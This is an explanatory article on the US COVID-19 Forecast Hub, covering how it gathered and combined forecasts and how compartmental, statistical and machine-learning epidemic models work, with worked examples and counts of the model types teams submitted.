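# Statistical, compartmental and machine-learning models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

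## What the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected and published

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub gathers short-term forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States from many independent teams, in one format, and combines them into a single forecast. The Reich Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in early April 2020 in partnership with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC posted summaries of the forecasts on its website every week, and its director occasionally used them in public briefings.

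The teams used very different methods. Some wrote equations for how infection passes through a population (compartmental models and their relatives), some extended patterns in past counts (statistical models), and some trained flexible algorithms such as neural networks (machine-learning models). All of them forecast the same quantities on the same weekly schedule, before anyone knew the outcome. The Hub's archive is therefore a good place to look for evidence on which approach forecasts better, and it also records which approaches people chose. How well it can answer either question depends a good deal on which forecasts the Hub requested and accepted.

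### Who took part

Anyone could submit forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The contributors listed on its website include university groups, companies such as Microsoft and Walmart, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and private individuals working alone. The affiliations in the consortium's author list include a high school in Clarksville, Maryland.

*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Hub collected forecasts. During the first month, Hub staff downloaded forecasts that teams had put online, converted them to the common format and filed them. From May 2020, teams had to format and file their own forecasts. With its first forecast, each team also sent a short file listing the model's contributors, a licence for the data and a description of the method in under 200 characters. A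 longer description was optional. The Hub stored no model code, so readers who want to know what kind of model produced a forecast now have to rely largely on those descriptions and on whatever the team published elsewhere.

A team could enter several models but had to name one as "primary". Primary models went into the Hub's evaluations and combined forecast. "Secondary" models, which used substantially different methods, went only into the combined forecast, and minor variants went into neither.

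### What a submission contained

The Hub began with deaths and hospitalizations and added cases in July 2020. Case and death forecasts were mostly weekly totals, while hospitalization forecasts were for daily admissions. Cases and deaths meant those in the data that Johns Hopkins University compiled from state and local health departments, so a team was forecasting reports, with all their delays and corrections, and not the true course of the disease. The inventory by Cramer and colleagues, with closing dates from the Hub's website, comes to this:

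| Outcome | Places | How far ahead teams could forecast | Quantiles | First combined forecast | Hub stopped accepting forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative deaths | States, nation | 20 weeks | 23 | April 2020 | March 2023 |
| Weekly deaths | States, nation | 20 weeks | 23 | June 2020 | March 2023 |
| Weekly cases | Counties, states, nation | 8 weeks | 7 | July 2020 | February 2023 |
| Daily hospitalizations | States, nation | 130 days | 23 | December 2020 | May 2024 |

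A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it predicts. The Hub stored forecasts at long horizons but built its combined forecast only for one to four weeks ahead. According to *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022), CDC set the four-week limit because forecasts at that horizon would be useful to health officials and still reasonably reliable.

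A submission could include a single best guess, but the more important part was the quantile forecast, a set of values that each came with a stated probability that the outcome would be at or below it. For deaths, the 23 probability levels ran from 0.01 through 0.5 (the median) to 0.99. These levels give the median and eleven prediction intervals, each bounded by a pair of quantiles. The 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, for example, bound the 95% interval. The Hub used only seven levels for cases because it also accepted case forecasts for more than 3,000 US counties, and more levels would have made the files unwieldy.

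Quantiles are compact and easy to score, but they leave out some information. The files don't show how far outcomes might exceed the 0.99 quantile, or whether a team expected deaths to be high in the same scenarios where cases were high.

### One forecast, from submission to publication

The Hub's weeks ran from Sunday to Saturday. Under its rules, any forecast of deaths in Ohio dated from Tuesday 6 October to Monday 12 October 2020, for example, had the same one-week-ahead target, the week ending Saturday 17 October. The outcome was the Johns Hopkins cumulative count on the 17th minus the count on the 10th. The end of that week was five days away for a team that filed on the Monday and eleven days away for a team that filed on the previous Tuesday.

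The team fills in a spreadsheet with one row for each number. Each row lists the date of the forecast, the target ("1 wk ahead inc death"), the Saturday on which the target week ends, a code for the state, the type of prediction, the quantile level and the value. If the team enters 90 at the 0.025 level, 120 at 0.5 and 160 at 0.975 for Ohio, its median forecast is 120 deaths, and it gives a 95% chance that the state will report between 90 and 160 that week. A team covering weekly deaths in all fifty states and the nation at four horizons would file 4,692 quantile values every week.

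Each team uploaded its file to a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. A script there checked, among other things, that the dates agreed, that the file used the required quantile levels, that no value was negative and that the values rose with their probabilities. It also rejected files that arrived more than two days after their stated date. These checks covered only the form of the file, and the Hub did not reject forecasts because the numbers looked odd or the team lacked credentials. The repository recorded when each file arrived, which made it hard for a team to improve a forecast once the outcome was known. Teams that found a bug could replace a file if they attested that the new version used only data available at the original date, and the old version stayed in the record.

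Passing these checks put a forecast in the archive. To enter the combined forecast it had to meet further conditions, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub listed on its website. Forecasts that arrived by 3 pm Eastern time on Monday were sure of consideration. Each had to include every quantile and every horizon in the combination. Forecasts of cumulative deaths faced tests of plausibility as well:

- The team could give at most a 10% chance to a fall in the cumulative total over the first week. Such a total can fall only when someone revises the data.
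- No quantile could decrease from one horizon to the next.
- The forecast number of deaths could not exceed the population of the place.

Until late July 2020, the Hub's staff also checked forecasts by eye and removed any that were out of line with the data. From December 2020 to July 2021, the Hub compared each hospitalization forecast with the previous week's average and left out those too far from it. The rules list no comparable numerical test for weekly deaths or cases, so an implausible forecast of either could be included.

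On Monday the Hub combined the eligible forecasts by taking their median at each quantile level. For Ohio in the week ending 17 October, for example, the combined forecast's 0.975 quantile was the median of the eligible models' 0.975 quantiles. The Hub used the same method for the other 22 levels and for the other horizons and states, then sent the combined forecast to CDC for publication.

### The baseline

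In May 2020 the Hub created a deliberately naive model, the baseline, and ran it alongside the teams' models as a standard of comparison. Its central forecast is that next week will be the same as last week. The spread around that value is based on the size of past week-to-week changes in the series.

Ray and colleagues describe the procedure, which collects all past differences between consecutive weekly counts for each place and adds the same differences with their signs reversed. If a state reported 280, 310 and 300 deaths in three successive weeks, the differences are +30 and −10, and the full set is −30, −10, +10 and +30. Next week's forecast is 300 plus a draw from that set. Because the set is symmetric, the median forecast is 300, whatever the recent trend. For two weeks ahead, the procedure adds a second draw to the first, so the uncertainty widens with the horizon. Any quantile below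 zero is set to zero.

The baseline contains no epidemiology and cannot predict a rise or a fall. A model that does worse than the baseline over a long period has added little of use, at least by the measure chosen.

### How the Hub combined the forecasts

An ensemble is a forecast made by combining several models. The Hub twice changed how it combined them, and both changes affected how much influence any one model could have.

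From 13 April to 21 July 2020, the ensemble was a plain average of the eligible models at each quantile level. In the week of 28 July, the Hub switched to the median because of outlying forecasts, which Ray and colleagues attributed to software errors, wrong assumptions and models that handled irregular data poorly. Suppose five models give central forecasts of 180, 200, 210, 230 and 9,000 weekly deaths. The mean is 1,964, which is too far from any of the forecasts to be useful to a hospital. The median is 210, and would still be 210 if the last figure were 90,000. Because the median depends on which side of it a forecast falls and not on how far away it is, bad forecasts can drag it to an extreme only when about half the models go wrong in the same direction.

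On Monday 15 February 2021, Ohio's data showed a large spike in reported deaths, and by the following Monday Johns Hopkins had redistributed those deaths over earlier weeks. Forecasts that teams made in between differed by orders of magnitude. Ray and colleagues, who kept computing the mean for comparison, found that the mean and the median scored about the same in most weeks but that the mean occasionally failed badly, as it did in this case. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) compared the two methods on about 18 months of the Hub's death forecasts. The median was 7% more accurate for weekly deaths and 43% more accurate for cumulative deaths.

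A drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how far a lone model departs from the rest, even when that model is right. In July 2021, at the start of the wave caused by the Delta variant, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub that predicted rapid growth in cases, and it could barely move the median.

Weighting the models by their record is the obvious remedy, and Ray and colleagues had been testing versions of it since the summer of 2020. In the week of 15 November 2021 the Hub adopted one for deaths. It picked the ten models with the lowest error over the previous twelve weeks and gave each a weight proportional to exp(−θ × s), where s is the model's recent error relative to the others and θ is a number that the Hub re-estimated every week. With θ at zero all ten count equally, and as θ grows the weight shifts to the best performers. The ensemble was then a weighted median, the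 lowest value at which the models forecasting that value or less hold at least half the total weight. (Taylor and Taylor date the weighted ensemble to the week of 27 September 2021. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's own timeline gives a different change for that week, a cut in the horizons for cases and hospitalizations, and Ray and colleagues also place the weighting in November.)

The Hub kept the unweighted median for cases because, in a trial that began in May 2021, weighting had improved the death forecasts but worsened the case forecasts. Ray and colleagues think this is because cases rise before deaths, which gives death models an early signal, while cases have no equally clear leading indicator. A few death models stayed accurate for long periods. Karlen-pypm, by contrast, had the best case forecasts in the Hub as the Delta wave took off, but the worst a few weeks later, when the wave began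 to wane and the model still projected growth. Because the weights were based on past performance, they were increasing the model's influence just as its accuracy collapsed. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave of January 2022, and that month the Hub capped the weight of any single model in the trained ensemble.

### Forecasts and scenario projections

The Hub was meant to collect only forecasts, which are statements about what will happen. Epidemiologists also publish scenario projections, which describe what would happen under stated assumptions, for example that a new variant spreads or that half the population takes a booster. According to CDC's explainer *Behind the Model*, forecasts usually cover one to four weeks, while scenario models often cover months or years. A separate project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, collects the longer projections, and CDC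 uses them in its seasonal outlooks.

If the assumptions behind a projection never come true, comparing it with the data is a poor test of the model. A forecast is scored against the data whether or not its assumptions hold. Teams in the Forecast Hub made their own assumptions about future distancing rules, vaccination and variants, but those were part of the forecast, so a team that guessed wrong about a lockdown received a worse score.

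### Growth, closure and the present Hub

The hub received forecasts from fewer than ten models in its first weeks. By 3 May 2022 its archive held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models. In a typical week, 37 primary models had forecast weekly deaths, 30 had forecast cases and 11 had forecast hospitalizations. Other groups copied the design, including the organizers of a European hub that began collecting forecasts in February 2021.

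From September 2021, the Hub's main ensemble forecast cases only one week ahead and hospitalizations only two, because longer forecasts had proved unreliable. CDC stopped publicizing case forecasts in December 2021. Case and death forecasts ended in early 2023. The original Hub accepted its last hospitalization forecasts at the end of April 2024 and closed to submissions on 1 May, within days of a pause in mandatory hospital reporting that lasted until November.

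CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics now runs the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams still send 23 quantiles, now for weekly hospital admissions in the current week and the next three. Since June 2025, the Hub has also accepted forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. The ensemble is again an unweighted median. For the update of 16 October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* page listed 13 eligible forecasts of admissions from 12 groups, about as many as the original Hub typically received for hospitalizations, and four forecasts of emergency visits from three groups. CDC cautions on the same page that a single model can beat the ensemble, especially when the ensemble combines only a few models.

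## How compartmental, statistical and machine-learning models produce a forecast

Teams in the Hub all had to turn much the same data, a series of reported counts ending shortly before the deadline, into quantiles for the coming weeks. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods into mechanistic models (those that represent transmission explicitly), statistical and machine-learning models, and hybrids. To forecast a few weeks ahead, all of these models need an estimate of how fast the epidemic is growing and a rule, explicit or implicit, for how that growth will change.

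### A worked forecast

Suppose a state reports 1,000 cases one week, 1,200 the next and 1,440 the week after, so cases are growing by 20% a week. Forecasters often work with the logarithms of counts because steady percentage growth then becomes a straight line. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly, 2022) defines the growth rate as the rate of change of log cases. In this example, the growth rate is 0.182 a week, the natural logarithm of 1.2.

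Three simple rules for future growth give very different forecasts:

| Rule | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth (the baseline's median) | 1,440 | 1,440 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Growth stays at 20% a week | 1,728 | 2,074 | 2,488 | 2,986 |
| The weekly rise in the logarithm shrinks by a fifth each week | 1,666 | 1,872 | 2,056 | 2,215 |

Under the last rule, the weekly increase in the logarithm of cases falls from 0.182 to 0.146 in the first week and to 0.075 in the fourth, when cases grow by about 8%.

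The highest forecast is 20% above the lowest one week ahead and more than double it by the fourth week. All three rules start from the same three counts, so the gap comes entirely from what the forecaster assumes about growth after the data end, and the counts don't show which rule is right.

### Compartmental models

A compartmental model divides a population into groups and uses equations to move people between them. The simplest is the SIR model, with groups for susceptible people (S), infectious people (I) and recovered people (R). Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, give an equation for the rate at which each group changes:

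dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

N is the size of the population. The transmission rate, β, combines the number of contacts that an infectious person has each day with the chance of passing on the infection at each one, as *Epidemiological models and COVID-19* explains. Only a share S/N of those contacts are with susceptible people, so I infectious people cause βSI/N new infections a day. The recovery rate, γ, is one divided by the average infectious period. If people stay infectious for five days on average, γ is 0.2 and a fifth of the infectious group recovers each day. (The R in these equations is a number of people and has nothing to do with the reproduction numbers R0 and Rt.)

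A computer starts with an estimate of each group's size and applies the equations repeatedly in small time steps. For example, a population of one million might have 900,000 susceptible and 5,000 infectious people, with a β of 0.25 and a γ of 0.2. On the first day, about 0.25 × 0.9 × 5,000 = 1,125 people catch the infection and 1,000 recover, so the infectious group grows to 5,125. Repeating this step for a week increases the group by roughly 19%, close to the weekly growth in the worked forecast. The modeller must then convert infections into reported cases by multiplying them by the share that testing detects and allowing for delays.

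R0 follows from the same two rates. One infectious person in a wholly susceptible population infects β people a day for an average of 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. Substituting R0 into the second equation gives

dI/dt = γI(R0 × S/N − 1)

Infections therefore rise when R0 × S/N is above 1, the epidemic threshold, and fall when it is below 1. When everyone is susceptible, an outbreak grows only if R0 is above 1. If R0 is 3, infections start to fall once fewer than a third of people are still susceptible, although many more people catch the infection after that.

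Rt is the equivalent figure for a particular moment. In the SIR model it equals β(t)/γ × S(t)/N, where β(t) is the transmission rate at time t. Suppose that R0 is 3, distancing has halved contacts and a quarter of the population is immune. Rt is then 3 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 1.13. If people resume half of the contacts they had given up, Rt rises to about 1.7, while R0 is still 3. A forecaster in October 2020 who knew the original virus's R0 exactly would still have needed to know how much contact people were having and how many were immune.

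People who catch COVID-19 are not infectious straight away. The SEIR model adds an exposed group (E) for those who are infected but cannot yet infect others:

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

The equations for S and R stay the same, and 1/σ is the average time in the exposed group. R0 is still β/γ because everyone who enters the exposed group eventually becomes infectious. But each round of infection takes longer, so an epidemic with the same R0 above 1 grows more slowly.

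*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2020) describes two far more elaborate versions. Metapopulation models give each region or age group its own compartments and link them through commuting, air travel or surveys of who meets whom. Agent-based models simulate individual people on a network of contacts. This detail helps modellers estimate the effect of closing schools, but for a four-week forecast they still have to assume a level of transmission for next week.

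### Growth rates and reproduction numbers

In the SIR model, the infectious group grows at a daily rate r = γ(Rt − 1), where 1/γ is the infectious period in days, so Rt = 1 + r/γ. The worked series grows by 0.182 a week on the log scale, or 0.026 a day. With an infectious period of five days, Rt is 1 + 0.026 × 5, or about 1.13. With seven days, it is about 1.18.

The Rt inferred from a growth rate depends on the assumed generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infection of someone they infect. In an SEIR model with four days in the exposed group and two in the infectious group, the same growth implies an Rt of 1.16. If everyone passed on the infection exactly seven days after catching it, Rt would be 1.20, using the formula R = e^(rT), which *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* applies to mosquito-borne viruses.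 Researchers often estimate growth from case counts and then infer R, according to *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data*.

All these models will give the same four-week forecast if Rt holds steady. With growth of 20% a week, the inferred Rt is 1.13 for a five-day infectious period and 1.18 for a seven-day one. Running the SIR model forward with either pair of values reproduces the 20% weekly growth and gives a forecast of 2,986 cases in the fourth week. But an Rt of 1.18 on its own is not enough to determine the forecast, because it implies about 2,960 cases in the fourth week if the infectious period is seven days and about 3,950 if it is five. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains that the reproductive number describes spread per generation of infection and contains no information about how fast cases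 rise in calendar time.

R matters much more for longer-range questions. If R is 1.18, preventing about 15% of transmission would stop the growth. R also determines the eventual size of an epidemic. By Huang and Morris's formula for the final state of an SIR epidemic, about 22% of a fully susceptible population is eventually infected if R0 is 1.13, and about 29% if R0 is 1.18. Those two epidemics could be indistinguishable for the first month. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* calls R the strength of an epidemic and r its speed, and argues that research has paid too much attention to R and too little to r.

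### UMass-MechBayes

*Real-Time Mechanistic Bayesian Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Gibson, Reich and Sheldon, 2020) describes UMass-MechBayes, a compartmental model. Its developers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst used it to send the Hub weekly death forecasts from 10 May 2020.

The core is an SEIR model with two more groups, one for people who will die and one for people who have died, so that deaths trail infections by a realistic delay. What makes it usable is a transmission rate that can change every day:

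log β(t) = log β(t−1) + a random step with a standard deviation of 0.2

This is a random walk. A typical step raises or lowers transmission by about a fifth, and many steps in the same direction can match the effect of a lockdown or reopening without the date of either as an input. Gibson and colleagues compared several versions of MechBayes but left out one with a constant β because it can't fit the data adequately.

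The share of infections reported as cases follows its own random walk, starting around 30%. In a retrospective test, the full model's forecasts of weekly state deaths were off by 28 on average. A version that used only deaths was off by 38, and one that used cases and deaths but fixed the share of infections reported was off by 135. As testing expanded in 2020, each death came with more reported cases, which the version with a fixed share could not account for.

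MechBayes fits its model using Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity before anyone looks at the data. Its priors put the exposed period near four days, the infectious period near two (since people often isolate once they have symptoms), the share of infections that end in death near 1%, and the initial R0 near 3. The method then gives more weight to combinations of values that better reproduce the reported cases and deaths. The resulting posterior distribution has no convenient formula, so a sampling algorithm draws 1,000 combinations from it, each with its own history of transmission.

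The program runs every combination forward from the last day of data and adds random reporting noise. The 0.975 quantile for a given week is the number of deaths that 97.5% of these simulated futures stay at or below. During the forecast period, the program stops varying β and holds it at its average over the last ten days of data, so MechBayes does not predict changes in behaviour. Apart from the gradual loss of susceptible people, it follows the second row of the worked forecast. The width of its intervals reflects uncertainty about the present and noise in reporting, but not the possibility of a new lockdown.

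Between May and October 2020, 94.8% of outcomes fell inside MechBayes's 95% intervals, and its average error was 33 deaths, against 47 for the baseline. Its advantage was large in July, when deaths were rising fast, and small when they were flat or falling. The delay between infection and death helps the model, because many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected. But its errors could be large. Its four-week forecast for Florida on 25 July 2020 was 2,861 deaths too high because it extended a steep recent rise that then slowed.

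Reporting errors caused similar trouble. On 25 June 2020 New Jersey reported nearly 1,600 deaths in one day because it had begun to count probable COVID-19 deaths. A model with flexible transmission will fit such a jump as a surge in infections. The MechBayes team therefore checked plots and news reports every week and spread the excess deaths over earlier days by hand, so the forecasts it sent to the Hub depended partly on human judgement about the data.

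### The renewal equation

A semi-mechanistic model can keep the idea that infections cause infections and do without most of the compartments. Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, use two programs built on the renewal equation, which in simplified form is

infections today = Rt × the sum over past days j of w(j) × infections j days ago

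The weights w(j) add up to one and describe the generation interval. Suppose that a quarter of transmission happens three days after infection, half after four days and a quarter after five, and that there were 120 new infections three days ago, 110 four days ago and 100 five days ago. The weighted sum is 110. If Rt is 1.2, the equation gives 132 new infections today. Tomorrow's figure uses the same rule, shifted by a day.

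The weights represent the biology of transmission, and a statistical model estimates how Rt has changed. One of the two programs, EpiEstim, estimates Rt over a sliding window, and Banholzer and colleagues tried windows from one day to two weeks. Shorter windows detect real changes sooner but make the estimates noisier. The other program, EpiNow2, can let Rt follow a random walk or another flexible curve, and it models the delay between infection and report. It can also reduce Rt as the number of susceptible people falls, because a renewal model would otherwise let infections grow indefinitely if Rt stayed above 1.

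Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) held future Rt constant in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, as the MechBayes team did. They describe this as roughly continuing the latest exponential trend in infections. Until 9 November 2020, their model fixed Rt from two weeks before the forecast date. From then on, it fixed Rt at the forecast date, which gave a more stable estimate. Two teams using the same equation and data can submit different forecasts because they make different choices like this one.

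### Autoregressive models

Statistical models dispense with infection altogether and forecast the series from its own past. An autoregression predicts each value from earlier values. Let y(t) be the cases in week t, and let g(t) be the week's growth on the log scale, log y(t) − log y(t−1). A simple model is

g(t+1) = a + φ × g(t) + e(t+1)

where e is random error. Written in counts, it predicts next week's logarithm from the last two:

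log y(t+1) = a + (1 + φ) log y(t) − φ log y(t−1) + e(t+1)

The forecaster estimates a and φ by regression on past weeks. If a is zero, φ is the share of this week's growth that carries over into the next. In the three rows of the worked forecast, a φ of 0 gives 1,440 in the fourth week, 0.8 gives 2,215 and 1 gives 2,986. An autoregression can therefore reproduce the constant growth of a short SIR forecast, or predict slowing growth if past growth has tended to fade.

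The forecast's quantiles come from the distribution of the errors. If the weekly error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale and φ is 0.8, the 95% interval one week ahead runs from about 1,370 to 2,030 cases. By the fourth week it runs from about 940 to 5,200, because an error in the first week alters growth in every later week. Even if a and φ are exactly right, the four-week interval includes both a fall below the present level and a rise to more than three times it.

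Reported cases drop at weekends, so Banholzer and colleagues fit a seasonal autoregression to the difference in log cases between each day and the same weekday a week earlier, with a term for recent errors. They re-estimate the model for each forecast on the previous two months of data. The model contains no incubation period, generation interval or population size, and the same software could forecast other time series, such as electricity demand.

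### The Los Alamos growth-rate model

LANL-GrowthRate, Los Alamos National Laboratory's entry in the Hub, mainly models how case growth will change. *COFFEE* (Castro, Fairchild and colleagues, 2021) defines a daily growth rate κ, roughly today's new cases divided by all cases up to yesterday. If a state reports 1,000 new cases after 50,000 earlier ones, κ is 0.02. If it keeps reporting 1,000 a day, κ falls to about 0.017 ten days later because the cumulative total keeps growing.

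The program first runs five outlier-detection algorithms and adjusts any day that at least three of them flag. It then takes the last 42 days of κ, transforms them to keep forecasts between 0 and 1, and fits a straight line with day-of-week effects to the first 28 of those days. It also calculates the path κ would take if daily cases stayed at their recent average. The forecast blends the two, moving gradually from the trend line to the constant-cases path. With one setting, the trend line has full weight on the first day, three quarters on the eighth and none from the fifteenth.

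Castro and colleagues assume that growth and decline in cases both tend to fade, because people take precautions or governments impose them when cases rise, and people relax when cases fall. They don't try to predict when a particular government will act.

To estimate how fast they fade, the program tries many settings on the 14 most recent days, which it left out of the first fit, and gives each setting a probability based on how closely it matched the data from those days. Then it refits the trend to the last 28 days and simulates many futures, drawing a new setting each time and adding noise to the counts. It forecasts deaths by multiplying a moving average of cases by an estimated ratio of deaths to cases, which has its own trend.

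COFFEE is hard to classify as either statistical or compartmental. It forecasts with regression, but its equation also multiplies κ by the share of the initially susceptible population that remains susceptible, and Castro and colleagues call it a dynamic susceptible-infectious model. They treat the size of the initially susceptible population as uncertain and draw it from between 40% and 70% of the total population.

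### Machine-learning models

A machine-learning model also forecasts from past data, but the person building it doesn't write down the form of the relationship. It usually starts with a large table in which each row describes one place in one past week. The columns hold recent counts and growth rates, and perhaps data on neighbouring states, vaccination or the weather. The last column holds the outcome, such as log growth over the following two weeks. In the worked example, the columns would include log cases of 7.27, 7.09 and 6.91 for the latest week and the two before it. These earlier values are called lagged data.

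Boosted trees are one way to learn from such a table. A decision tree splits the rows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether growth last week was above 10% and, if so, whether it was higher than the week before. Each final group gets one prediction. Boosting starts with a crude forecast, fits a small tree to its errors, adds a fraction of that tree's correction, and repeats this hundreds of times. A random forest grows its trees separately and averages their predictions. *Pandemic velocity* uses COVID-19 data and the characteristics of each population to predict deaths, with a random forest inside a compartmental framework.

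A neural network takes the same columns, computes weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a simple curved function and feeds the results into further layers of sums. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on past rows. To forecast quantiles, the designer can change how training counts errors. For the 0.975 quantile, for example, each case by which the outcome exceeds the forecast counts 39 times as much as each case by which it falls short. This pushes the forecast up until only about one outcome in forty exceeds it.

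The result is something like an autoregression in which φ depends on circumstances. If growth of 20% faded quickly in past weeks when neighbouring states had already peaked, and persisted when they hadn't, a tree or network can learn the difference without anyone specifying it. Adiga and colleagues list social media, weather and demographic data among the inputs that epidemic researchers have given to neural networks. This flexibility requires a table with enough examples of each circumstance. Trees are particularly limited because their predictions go flat outside the range of the training data, so if cases in the table never more than doubled in two weeks, the trees won't forecast that they will triple.

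### Where forecasts break down

All three kinds of model have trouble with changes in behaviour. Adiga and colleagues write that purely data-driven methods struggle when people adapt to an epidemic, because the methods don't represent what causes infections. A compartmental model can represent behaviour through β, but the forecaster still has to supply a value of β for next month. *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model* (O'Dea and Drake, 2022) ties transmission to vaccination and to Google's data on the time people spend at home, and also lets it drift. This helps explain transmission up to the present, but the mobility data stopped a few days before each forecast, and O'Dea and Drake filled the gap by repeating the last value.

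Assuming constant growth causes the largest errors at turning points. If cases in the worked example stay at 1,440, the constant-growth forecast for the fourth week is 107% too high and the fading-growth forecast is 54% too high. If 20% growth continues instead, the fading-growth forecast is 26% too low. Any rule that reduces the overshoot at a peak will also respond more slowly when cases are rising. In Banholzer and colleagues' study, both mechanistic and statistical models often overestimated the peaks, and most of the five models missed the decline in Arizona after January 2021 when forecasting two weeks ahead. Karlen-pypm overshot in this way during the Delta wave, as Ray (2021) showed for Missouri in *Predictive Modeling to Support Public Health*.

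An epidemic can also peak because too few susceptible people remain, and compartmental models should be better at predicting this. Over four weeks the effect is often small. If growth in the worked example continues at 20% a week, the state will report about 9,300 cases over that period. Suppose tests find one infection in four and five million people are susceptible. The infections use up less than 1% of them, and in an SIR model with a five-day infectious period, weekly growth falls from 20% to about 19%. If only 500,000 people are susceptible, the same number of infections cuts weekly growth to about 7%. An autoregression will miss the slowdown unless earlier waves ended in a similar way. A compartmental model will predict it if its estimate of the susceptible population is good, which depends on how many infections went unreported. Gibson and colleagues found that the assumed share of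 infections reported made little difference to forecasts in 2020, but they expected it to matter more as immunity built up.

Gibson and colleagues also argue that mechanistic models are the natural choice for a new disease, because they need few parameters and no data from past seasons. This is a good argument against using a large neural network in April 2020, but a weaker one against a small autoregression, which also has few parameters and can be fitted to two months of data. O'Dea and Drake cite the opposite argument, that simple statistical models adjust to the latest observations more readily than epidemiological models and so lose less accuracy when conditions change. They let the parameters of their own compartmental model drift over time to get some of that benefit.

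Pooling data from different states gives a machine-learning model more rows to train on, but not as many independent examples. Fifty states over twenty weeks give 1,000 rows. If the epidemic rose and fell at about the same time in most states, those rows may contain only one or two distinct turning points from which the model could learn how a wave ends.

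## How many Hub models were statistical

Several groups of researchers have sorted the Hub's models by kind and found that about half of those from the first year were compartmental. The rest included statistical models, neural networks and other machine-learning models, a couple of agent-based simulations, and ensembles that single teams had built from several models of their own. Whether statistical models were a minority, and how small a minority, depends on how many of the non-compartmental models are counted as statistical.

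### Death models up to early 2021

*Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (Taylor and Taylor, 2023) covers 49 teams that forecast cumulative deaths between late April 2020 and late January 2021. About half used compartmental models. The others used agent-based simulation, statistical models, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and other methods. The paper's week-by-week chart divides models only into compartmental models and alternatives, so the alternatives category gives only an upper limit for statistical models.

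Taylor and Taylor followed 60 models for longer, from May 2020 to January 2022, to compare the mean and median ensembles. SEIR models were the majority in the early weeks, but other types (neural networks, agent-based models, time-series models and fitted curves) became more common over time. Some of the added models were machine-learning models, so the trend doesn't show how much the statistical share grew.

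Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, give a finer breakdown. They added five models from the Hub's files to CDC's list, for a total of 74, and 61 of these forecast deaths. Two of the three researchers then read whatever they could find on each model, including journal papers, websites, blogs and the short descriptions teams had written for the Hub's database. In a few cases they wrote to the modellers. The two classified the models separately, agreed on 90% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

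About half of the models were compartmental, 38% were "non-mechanistic" and 12% were ensembles. Two models, under 4%, were agent-based. Non-mechanistic models are those that don't represent how the disease spreads, including regressions, time-series models, fitted curves and machine learning. *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, the coding appendix, classifies about 16% of all models as machine learning. Subtracting these from the 38% leaves about 22% that were statistical in the narrow sense, with neither transmission equations nor machine learning. That would be 13 of the 61 death models, or 16 of all 74.

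Rahmandad and colleagues, whose data end on 29 March 2021, coded each team by its most recent method. According to the appendix, teams that changed their approach mostly moved from curve fitting to compartmental models. The coding therefore leaves out some statistical models that were in use in spring 2020.

It also leaves out models that joined later. Cramer and colleagues counted 110 models by May 2022, so at least 36 were not on the earlier list of 74. The Hub's website lists several contributors that are not among the 61 death models and whose names suggest statistics or machine learning, such as MUNI-ARIMA (ARIMA is a standard family of autoregressive models), LUcompUncertLab-VAR_3streams (a VAR is an autoregression for several series at once), CUBoulder-COVIDLSTM (an LSTM is a type of neural network) and SGroup-RandomForest. This fits the trend that Taylor and Taylor saw, although names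 are an unreliable guide to methods.

All these figures count models and not forecasts. UChicago-CovidIL, which submitted three forecasts, and JHU_IDD-CovidSP, which submitted 173, each count once among the 61.

### A recount of the case models

In *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024) used the teams' own descriptions and keywords in the models' names to sort models that forecast cases between July 2020 and January 2022. Their tables have no statistical category and divide 43 models into 15 compartmental, 4 machine-learning, 10 ensemble, 5 hybrid and 9 "other".

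The 15 compartmental models include five versions of one Columbia University model, each with a different assumption about future contact rates. The ten ensembles include three models that the Hub ran. One of these is the naive baseline, which doesn't combine other models. Counting the Columbia model once and excluding the Hub's three leaves 36 models, 11 of them compartmental.

Chharia and colleagues describe each model in a line or two, and going by those descriptions, six of the nine "other" models are plainly statistical:

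- SigSci-TS forecasts cases with an ARIMA model.
- CEID-Walk is a random walk whose step size comes from the last few observations.
- UMich-RidgeTfReg predicts each day's cases from earlier days with ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients.
- RobertWalraven-ESG fits a lopsided bell curve with four parameters: its height, its position and how fast it rises and falls.
- MIT_ISOLAT-Mixtures adds several bell curves together.
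- JCB-PRM extrapolates from how societies and governments have typically responded to a given level of infections and deaths.

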